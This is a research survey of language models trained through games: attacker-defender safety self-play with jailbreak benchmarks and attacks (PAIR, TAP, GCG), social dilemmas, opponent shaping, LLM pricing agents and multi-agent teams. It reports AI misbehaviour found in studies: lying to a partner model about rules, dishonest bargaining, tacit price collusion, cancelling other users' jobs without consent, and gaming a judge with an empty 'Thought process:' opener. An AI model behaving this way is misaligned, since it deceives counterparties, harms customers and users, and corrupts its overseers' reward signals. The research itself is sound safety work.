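*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a safety training method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a benign request.

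Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. The attacker gets the opposite. Let V be the defender's average reward at equilibrium. The defender could switch to refusing everything, and since no switch can help it, V must be at least 0. The attacker could switch to sending one prompt x every time, and since that can't help either, the defender must earn at least V on x. Together,

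defender's reward on any prompt x ≥ V ≥ reward for always refusing = 0,

which rules out a reward of −1 on any prompt.

The theorem describes what an equilibrium would be like, but Liu and colleagues say it doesn't show that training will reach one. "Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge, so if the judge misclassifies a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium.

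The rewards based on the judge's labels must also add up to the reward the proof assumes. In practice, the defender gains or loses one amount for whether its response is harmful, and another for whether it refuses when it should. If both amounts are 1, the totals are as follows.

| Defender's response | Judge considers the prompt harmful | Judge considers the prompt benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | +2 | 0 |
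| Answers harmlessly | 0 | +2 |
| Answers harmfully | −2 | 0 |

A harmful answer to a supposedly benign prompt earns 0, the same as a refusal, so the theorem wouldn't rule out the harmful answer. The guarantee carries over to this reward only if the amount for harm is larger than the amount for refusal.

Both players also earn small rewards for using the required format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the intent of the original request. These rewards don't cancel between the players, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft versions of rules, and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to a game where players must obey those rules. But one rule forbids the defender to refuse benign requests, and the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything. The argument needs a different fallback strategy for the defender, such as refusing harmful requests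 and answering benign ones safely.

### How far the defenders got

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with an automated attacker that adapts to the model. The four models that had already had safety training improved by 33% to 45% on average across nine measures of resisting harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B.

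| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak (fixed adversarial prompts) | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench (fixed adversarial prompts) | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR (adaptive, one turn) | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive, several turns) | 76.0% | 66.0% |

The fifth model was a version of Llama with its safety training removed. Its failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the share of benign requests it answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

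Training against an opponent that was also learning helped both sides. A defender trained only on fixed attacks, with the same additional supervised examples as the self-play defender, still failed on 50.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, though the two did equally well on a benchmark called DAN. An attacker trained against a frozen defender came to rely on a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

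But the trained pairs were probably not at equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its partner's attacks, yet the WildJailbreak prompts succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time against the five trained models. If the training judge would score those responses the same way, an attacker could do much better by sending similar prompts, a profitable deviation that the trained attacker had not learned.

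### A game that is deliberately not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with much of this design. Their system, AdvGame, trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe as a defender.

They also object to giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker can win by making the defender produce it. Even if training worked perfectly, it would solve a different game from the one the designer intended. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign request as harmful.

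| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal under plain negation | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Deflect | Anything but a good deflection, including gibberish | Compliance |
| Benign | Comply | Anything but a helpful answer, including gibberish | Deflection |

The objection applies less directly to Self-RedTeam. Its judge would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, which would earn the defender the full reward on a benign prompt. The labels don't reward useful answers over harmless nonsense, and the designers mix in ordinary supervised examples to protect the quality of conversation.

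Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if the policies are tables and each player pays a KL penalty of strength β. The defender sees the prompt before it replies, so its best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. Its equilibrium policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and R the defender's reward for reply y to prompt x. The attacker then has a single best policy against that defender. At the β of 0.1 that they use, a reply worth 1 less than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. It never becomes impossible, so even at equilibrium this defender is only very nearly safe.

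This order of moves makes the game easier than matching pennies, where neither player sees the other's choice. A defender that stored a separate reply for every prompt would have a fixed target and no reason to cycle. A neural network may still cycle, because its replies to different prompts depend on the same weights.

The uniqueness argument also has a gap. It assumes the defender's ideal reply can depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful request and a benign one into the same text, the best reply depends on how often that text comes from each kind of request, so the defender's target again changes with the attacker's behavior.

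### What made AdvGame work

AdvGame's judge compares two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. Training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Paulus and colleagues chose this method because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently.

For stability, the trainer generates both players' text with running averages of their weights, not with the newest weights. This only approximates an average of the policies, but the difference should be small if the average covers only recent checkpoints. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average reaches back about 20 steps. (Read literally, their formula would instead give 95% of the weight to the newest model, which would hardly be an average at all.)

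They then removed these features one at a time. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
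| AdvGame, judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and scores instead of comparisons | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Training the attacker made the smallest difference, less than the pairwise judge or the averaging, even though an adapting opponent is central to the game-theoretic design. When the attacker learned only to produce the right format, the defender lost less than half a point on HarmBench and about 8 points on WildJailbreak.

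When responses were scored individually, both players' rewards looked better during training, but the defender did worse on the benchmarks. The two sets of curves came from different judges, so they weren't comparable, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the weaker judge.

Removing the averaging hurt results the most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to each other's latest changes, but ordinary instability in a single learner could also explain the result. Running the unaveraged version against a frozen attacker would help separate these explanations. Better evidence comes from small zero-sum games, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. In *EMAgnet* (2026), each player is penalized for moving away from a running average of its own weights. In Kuhn poker, that average was itself less exploitable than any of the policies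 trained by other methods.

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and its reward for the attacker. It did better than Self-RedTeam on all three tests. The GRPO version's training was unstable, though Paulus and colleagues don't claim that GRPO must always do worse in this setting.

AdvGame made the models safer but somewhat less helpful. Qwen answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's benign requests after training, down from 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. On a second set of benign requests, Llama improved slightly. The WildJailbreak result for Llama would not satisfy a designer who wanted a model that refuses only when it should, even if the model resists attacks well.

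### Is the guarantee only an average?

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) keep the opposed safety rewards but train separate attacker and defender models and treat the exchange as a sequential game. They aim for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be optimal after every possible prompt. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires this only for prompts that the attacker actually sends. They prove that if a safe fallback such as refusal is always available, every response the defender might give at a subgame perfect equilibrium is safe. They consider this stronger than Self-RedTeam's guarantee, which they say holds "only in expectation".

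Self-RedTeam's theorem covers every prompt, not just the average over prompts. But its proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models sample their replies. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the reward on each prompt, averaged over the sampled replies, is at least 0.

For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which the defender's best option is to refuse and earn 0. On another prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives a useful answer worth +1 with probability 60% and an unsafe one worth −1 with probability 40%. The defender would average +0.2 on that prompt, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it. The defender has no reason to improve its reply either, because it never receives the prompt. This is a Nash equilibrium with an unsafe defender. With rewards between −1 and 1,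 the theorem allows unsafe replies up to half the time on a prompt the attacker never sends. Subgame perfection excludes them, because refusing would always be better than the unsafe reply. The objection is therefore correct for sampled replies but not for prompts.

It is less clear that MAGIC's training benefits from the stronger definition. Training alternates between the defender and the attacker, freezing one while the other learns. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender learns only from prompts that the current attacker sends, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well it generalises. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and present the alternation as an approximation. They report that MAGIC defends better than their baselines, which include Self-RedTeam, without a loss of helpfulness.

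### What purpose-built opponents can win

Adaptive attacks on a frozen defender search for profitable deviations, so their success rates give a lower bound on its exploitability. Paulus and colleagues ran three established attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, against the Qwen defenders. PAIR and TAP rewrite requests in readable language, while GCG uses the model's weights to produce unreadable strings. AdvGame's attacker would be unlikely to find such strings because its KL penalty keeps it close to ordinary language.

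| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, PAIR succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model 18.5% of the time, half the rate in the table.

A stronger test would be to train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each finished defender, since attackers don't transfer well. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes large-scale attacker–defender self-play, reports that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and worse against others. Even when the defenders were learning too, a single defender wasn't enough, so the developers added many with different strengths to keep the attacker from relying on one universal attack.

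For poker and similar games, no published study seems to have trained a best response against a language model fine-tuned by self-play. The nearest example is Solly, which learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play but is a conventional reinforcement learning agent, not a language model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes training new opponents against versions of Solly frozen at several points in its training. The opponents won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly became harder to exploit but remained exploitable, and a better-trained opponent might have won more.

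Researchers have measured the exploitability of language models that weren't trained through self-play. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) reports an exploitability score of 67.2 for an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter model, and about 25 for the best program that language models wrote to play the game. These scores are based only on opponents from a fixed population, so an opponent trained specifically against the agent or program could do better. In two forms of poker, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that untuned models could beat some weaker programs but didn't approximate equilibrium play.

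*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) suggests one reason. It tested recent models on versions of matching pennies with unequal prizes, where the equilibrium requires players to choose at random with particular probabilities. An opponent fitted to half of each model's choices, and tested on the other half, earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the opponent's gain fell to 14% or less for every model, and was indistinguishable from zero for some. Much of the models' weakness was therefore in producing random choices rather than in working out which probabilities to use.

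Self-play might correct this, since predictable play loses to an opponent that adapts. That would be easy to test in Kuhn poker, where a single hand has only 12 distinct decision points. A tester could sample a SPIRAL model's move a few hundred times at each point, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and calculate the model's exploitability almost exactly.

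## What do language models learn when each is trained on its own conflicting reward?

Language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on conflicting rewards mostly learn to take as much as they can, even when they would all earn more by holding back. These runs settle on an equilibrium nobody wanted. Methods that account for the other agents' rewards or learning can produce cooperation, but not reliably, and some let one agent exploit another. In markets, the same behavior can be desirable because customers gain when sellers undercut each other.

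### Three social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues trained language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The simplest is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the rewards given in the first section. The prompt labels the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so that a model can't just recall the textbook answer.

In Split No-Comm, the agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, both agents see all the values, and they value at least one kind differently. Without talking, each agent states how many of each kind it wants. If the two requests for a kind add up to ten or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the items of that kind in proportion to the requests.

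Trust-and-Split applies the same rule to ten coins but adds private information and messages. Each agent has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents each send one message before making their requests. The game reveals both hands before the next round, which exposes any lie.

The pair does best when the agent with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which earns 100 points, an average of 50 per agent. If both agents ask for ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Yet within a single round, an agent always gets more coins by asking for more. When the agent with the losing hand also asks for ten, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

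### Greedy play in every model family

Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games when trained with multi-agent GRPO, which credits each agent's responses only for that agent's own return. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for all ten of every item, including those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

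Here, training had converged to an equilibrium that was bad for both players. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects. The same is true in the bargaining games when the partner always asks for everything.

Sharing one set of weights between the two seats doesn't favour cooperation, because the update for each response holds the other seat's behaviour fixed. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two separate copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the prisoner's dilemma and got the same result, mutual defection, in all five runs.

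The models' initial cooperativeness didn't prevent mutual defection because it didn't depend enough on whether their partners cooperated. If a partner keeps cooperating after a defection, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and training reinforces it. Once both agents defect, one that returns to cooperation alone earns 0. Initial cooperation can last only if the agents also punish defection.

### Does the fixed number of rounds explain it?

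In a prisoner's dilemma that always lasts ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect there. What they do in round nine then can't change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, so a designer who wanted cooperation in this game would want something that isn't an equilibrium.

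If the game instead continues after each round with probability 0.9, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Each expects a total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that switched to permanent defection would expect 5 + 9 = 14, and one that alternated between defecting and cooperating would expect about 26. Mutual defection, worth 10 to each agent, is still an equilibrium, so the agents could reach either one, a problem known as equilibrium selection.

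Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, so the known last round probably doesn't cause the greed. Policy gradients reinforce whatever earned reward against the partners met in training, rather than working backwards from the end of a game. Those partners didn't punish defection reliably enough to make it unrewarding.

### Training on the total

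The obvious fix is to give each agent the sum of both rewards, which turns the dilemma into a team game. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 each when paired together, almost the maximum of 50. But when paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

Summed rewards are thus a good solution for a developer who controls both agents. But if a company's agent will meet other companies' agents, training it on summed rewards would teach it to give way to anyone who asks for more.

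Prompting untrained models to play tit-for-tat didn't solve the problem either. They played it in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the two bargaining games.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' own remedy adapts Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small neural networks. It leaves the rewards alone and changes the credit each action receives. For agent 1 in round t,

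credit_t = A¹_t + β·γ·A²_t·Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k)·A¹_k.

A¹_t is agent 1's ordinary advantage, and A²_t is its partner's advantage in the same round. The sum runs over agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, so it is positive if agent 1 has been doing well lately. β scales the extra term, and setting β = 0 gives ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

For example, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose agent 1 cooperates in round two, which gives it an advantage of −0.3 and its partner an advantage of +2. If agent 1's advantage in round one was +1, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the credit is +0.51 and training makes cooperation more likely. If its advantage in round one was −1, the extra term is −0.81, so the credit is −1.11 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help its partner only when the game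 has been going well for the agent itself.

The derivation assumes that the partner chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. An agent can then influence its partner by making some of the partner's actions more rewarding than others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two players, which sums the extra term over all the other agents.

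Piche and colleagues also trained the agent against a buffer of its own past versions. The opponent came from this buffer in half of the games and was the current model in the rest. This table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named on the left, with columns for how its partner was trained.

| Agent's training | Partner: ordinary GRPO | Partner: summed rewards | Partner: Advantage Alignment |
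| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

One can read the table as a game between two developers who each choose a training method. If both choose summed rewards, either can gain slightly by switching to ordinary GRPO, so that pair of choices isn't an equilibrium. If both choose Advantage Alignment, a developer who switched to ordinary GRPO would see its reward fall from 41.6 to 30.0, so neither has reason to make that switch. Both choosing ordinary GRPO is also an equilibrium, but a developer who switched to Advantage Alignment would lose only 1.3 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. The choice between these two methods is therefore a kind of stag hunt. On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice for a developer who sees more than about a 10%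 chance that the other will use it too.

The Split No-Comm results follow the same pattern. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 109.8 each when paired with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents and a maximum of 127.5. They lost narrowly to a scripted greedy agent, 82.0 to 86.5. They also exploited a scripted agent that always cooperates, 134 to 102.7, so they don't cooperate unconditionally.

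### Which parts matter

Piche and colleagues then removed one component at a time and ran each version three times. The table shows the average reward when the trained agents play each other.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| No buffer of past versions | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| No baseline from games with the same random seed | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
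| No Advantage Alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

The Advantage Alignment term is the only component needed in all three games. Split No-Comm also required the buffer, since agents that trained only against their latest version went back to playing greedily. The baseline was needed in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free-form messages make returns very noisy.

Training drifts towards greed if the strength β is too small, but if β is too large, an agent can raise its credit by doing badly on purpose, because the extra term multiplies advantages and the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest values that reliably moved training away from greed, which were 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games.

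### Can a new learner exploit the result?

Piche and colleagues tested the finished agents by freezing them and training a new learner against them in Trust-and-Split with ordinary GRPO. This is the search for a profitable deviation described in the first section. Across eight runs, the new learner learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent responded to greedy play with greedy play, which made cooperation the better policy.

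An exact best response would still be greedy in the tenth round, when no punishment can follow. Against a fully cooperative partner, this earns 5 extra points in the half of games where the learner holds the losing hand. The gain averages about 0.25 points per round over ten rounds, too little to notice on a reward curve. The cooperative pair may therefore fall just short of an exact equilibrium, but the incentive to deviate is tiny.

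An untuned model did badly on the same test. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, a 7-billion-parameter learner took about 50 training steps to find a profitable strategy that included lying about the rules. For example, when the learner held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. In one exchange, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't address whether its partner might be lying. GPT-5 nano also accepted such false claims in a single run.

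Other bargaining experiments found similar dishonesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training either side for its own profit made that side bargain better but less honestly. This happened with no reward for deception and despite a penalty for drifting from the original model. When one set of weights played both sides, training reached a one-sided equilibrium with a lower total gain than before training.

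*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained two groups of agents in a simulated New York over ten rounds of fine-tuning. One group tried to reach its destinations, and the other tried to persuade these travellers to pass billboards. The travellers reached their destinations most often in round ten (57.3%, up from 46.0%), but they were hardest to lure in round eight, when 70.7% still passed a billboard. Results rose and fell between rounds and showed no sign of an equilibrium within the ten rounds.

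### When Advantage Alignment fails

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and two in Split No-Comm remained greedy. In the poor runs, the probabilities the text generator assigned to its outputs gradually diverged from those the trainer computed for the same outputs. The updates became unreliable, and the models stopped following the required format.

All the successes come from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs diverged. After about 400 steps, the outputs became much more random and then malformed. This failure differs from that of the greedy Qwen runs, which settled on an unwanted outcome.

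The method also requires the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. That was easy when one trainer trained both agents. Two companies would have to tell each other how well every round went for them, and each would have a reason to misreport it. Advantage Alignment is therefore not an independent learning rule in the sense that the theory in earlier sections requires.

### Steering another learner

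Advantage Alignment belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, which began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its weights θ¹ to raise its return V¹(θ¹, θ²), with the other agent's weights θ² held fixed. LOLA instead raises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η·∇_{θ²}V²(θ¹, θ²).

Δθ² is the step the other agent is about to take, and it depends on θ¹, so an agent can choose θ¹ partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. Two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the method requires the other agent's learning rule, accounts for only one update ahead, and uses second derivatives, which need compute that grows with the square of the number of weights, so it is ruled out for language models.

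Later methods learned by trial and error how an opponent reacts over many updates. M-FOS (2022) used one agent to play and another to direct it, and SHAPER (2024) merged the two into a single recurrent network. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with ShapeLLM.

In ShapeLLM, an ordinary learner plays five 20-round games in a row and updates its weights after each game. The shaper updates only after all five, on its total reward, so it gets credit for changes it caused in its partner. Its prompt contains the last round's moves and a count of all earlier outcomes. The shaper has no access to the partner's weights or rewards. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

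| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, shaping solved equilibrium selection. Nine in ten runs with ordinary learners settled on hare, but all runs with a shaper settled on stag. In chicken, each pair of ordinary learners settled on one of the two equilibria, but a shaper always reached the one where its partner swerves.

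The prisoner's dilemma result isn't an equilibrium. Defecting in every round earns at least 1 per round whatever the partner does, so the exploited agent could have gained at least 0.9. The shaper reached this result in stages. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. By then the partner may have sampled defection too rarely to learn that it earned more.

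Shaping can also lead to cooperation if the shaper is rewarded for it. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, all runs ended in cooperation. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards didn't produce mutual cooperation, because at the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while its partner defected.

These experiments show that an outsider can steer a learner without access to it, provided the learner keeps training on their interactions. They used one small model that answered with a single token, so they don't establish how easily anyone could shape a large model in conversation.

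### Pricing: when cooperation is the problem

Two sellers face the same dilemma, but society wants the opposite outcome. In the standard test market, each seller has a unit cost of 1, and its share of customers falls smoothly as its price rises. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives a competitive equilibrium price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, of about 1.93. The profits per potential customer below are calculated from the demand formula, with A's listed first.

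| | B charges 1.93 | B charges 1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A charges 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means overcharging customers. Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied this market with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the independent learners reached prices above the competitive level. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own and then returned to the high price.

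*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) confirmed the punishment by copying a running market and forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy. One period later, its rival's price fell by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money on the cut.

This result depends on the learning rule. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard algorithms in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm were pricing competitively, but two UCB learners kept prices near the ceiling. PPO, a policy-gradient method widely used to train language models, moved towards the competitive price in both kinds of market. Low regret alone doesn't ensure competition, because some coarse correlated equilibria of this market have high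 prices.

### Pricing agents that only follow prompts

Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market without training it further. In each of 300 periods, every agent saw recent prices and its own profits, wrote notes to itself and set a price. According to Garra, prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, although neither mentioned collusion. Prices were higher under the prompt that stressed long-run profit than under the one that said lower prices sell more. The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars, and inserting such notes into an agent's memory raised its prices.

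These agents' weights did not change, so the experiment shows how models already behave in a market, not what they would learn from training. That behavior varies widely by model and prompt. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price under the first prompt and 29% under the second. Lee prompted four inexpensive models in markets with four sellers. Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because they priced above even the monopoly level.

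How a company deploys the model also affects how its agents set prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they read the raw price history and set a price every period, but moved towards competition when they read a summary and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tuning the prompt automatically made tacit collusion more stable.

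### Pricing agents whose weights change

Training has so far tended to make language models price more competitively. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o one agent at a time, using supervised training on worked solutions to economic games, so the agents weren't learning from each other. The resulting agents charged less than the original model in a two-seller market.

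Tran and Yu did train through play, using GRPO and models of at most 4 billion parameters. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B priced far above the monopoly level. Within 50 updates of self-play, it reached roughly the competitive price by learning to add a fixed markup to its cost, regardless of what its rival did. Piche and colleagues wanted to avoid this greedy outcome, but in a market it benefits customers.

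The model learned to keep prices at the monopoly level when trained against a scripted rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against one that often undercut it. When Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

Forced price cuts showed a difference between the pairs that was not visible in their prices and profits. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither seller reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. These agents had learned to avoid punishment but had not learned to punish a rival's cut. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money. Only this second pair enforced its high prices, though cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.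 Such enforcement emerged in just four of nine runs.

A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more, but the model did not learn to wage one in any run. It tried a price war only 5 to 23 times per run in about 40,000 chances, too rarely for GRPO to reinforce the strategy. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one answer in ten and trained the model as if it had chosen that answer itself, it learned the strategy in every run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it without this help in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

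The language models may therefore have priced competitively in self-play because they explored little, and a method that explores more could lead them to collude. Advantage Alignment could also lead to collusion, because it teaches agents to reward good treatment and punish bad, which is how sellers sustain a cartel.

### One agent for each user

Conflicting goals can also hurt a group of agents that weren't trained together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The study used only prompts, with up to five recent models and 77 scenarios. Depending on the setting, the agents shared a budget for running researchers' jobs, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

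The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The team's agents could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared job budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
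| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Inaction was a bigger problem than selfishness. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some of the agents' behavior does look like a social dilemma. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. But episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it, so selfishness doesn't explain the low scores.

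In the group bookings, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order without reading it first. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when rerun without the check. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team to 95%, above the coordinator. Each agent still served only its own user in these tests, so much of the original shortfall came from poor procedure rather than the conflict between users' goals.

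## How do jointly trained language models exploit flaws in the training objective?

Jointly trained models exploit the same kinds of flaws as models trained alone, but one model's bad behaviour can also make bad behaviour rewarding for another. The group may then settle on behaviour that is a stable equilibrium under the rewards as written but useless to the designer. A flaw in the loss, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, can cause similar problems even when the reward is sound.

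### One model and a fixed judge

A language model can learn to exploit a fixed judge's errors without a second model learning alongside it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model using a larger language model as the judge, which compared each answer with a reference solution. In one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had learned to write only an opener such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

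Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which trick a model would exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore calculate a trick's exposure before training:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses using the trick × share of those the judge accepts.

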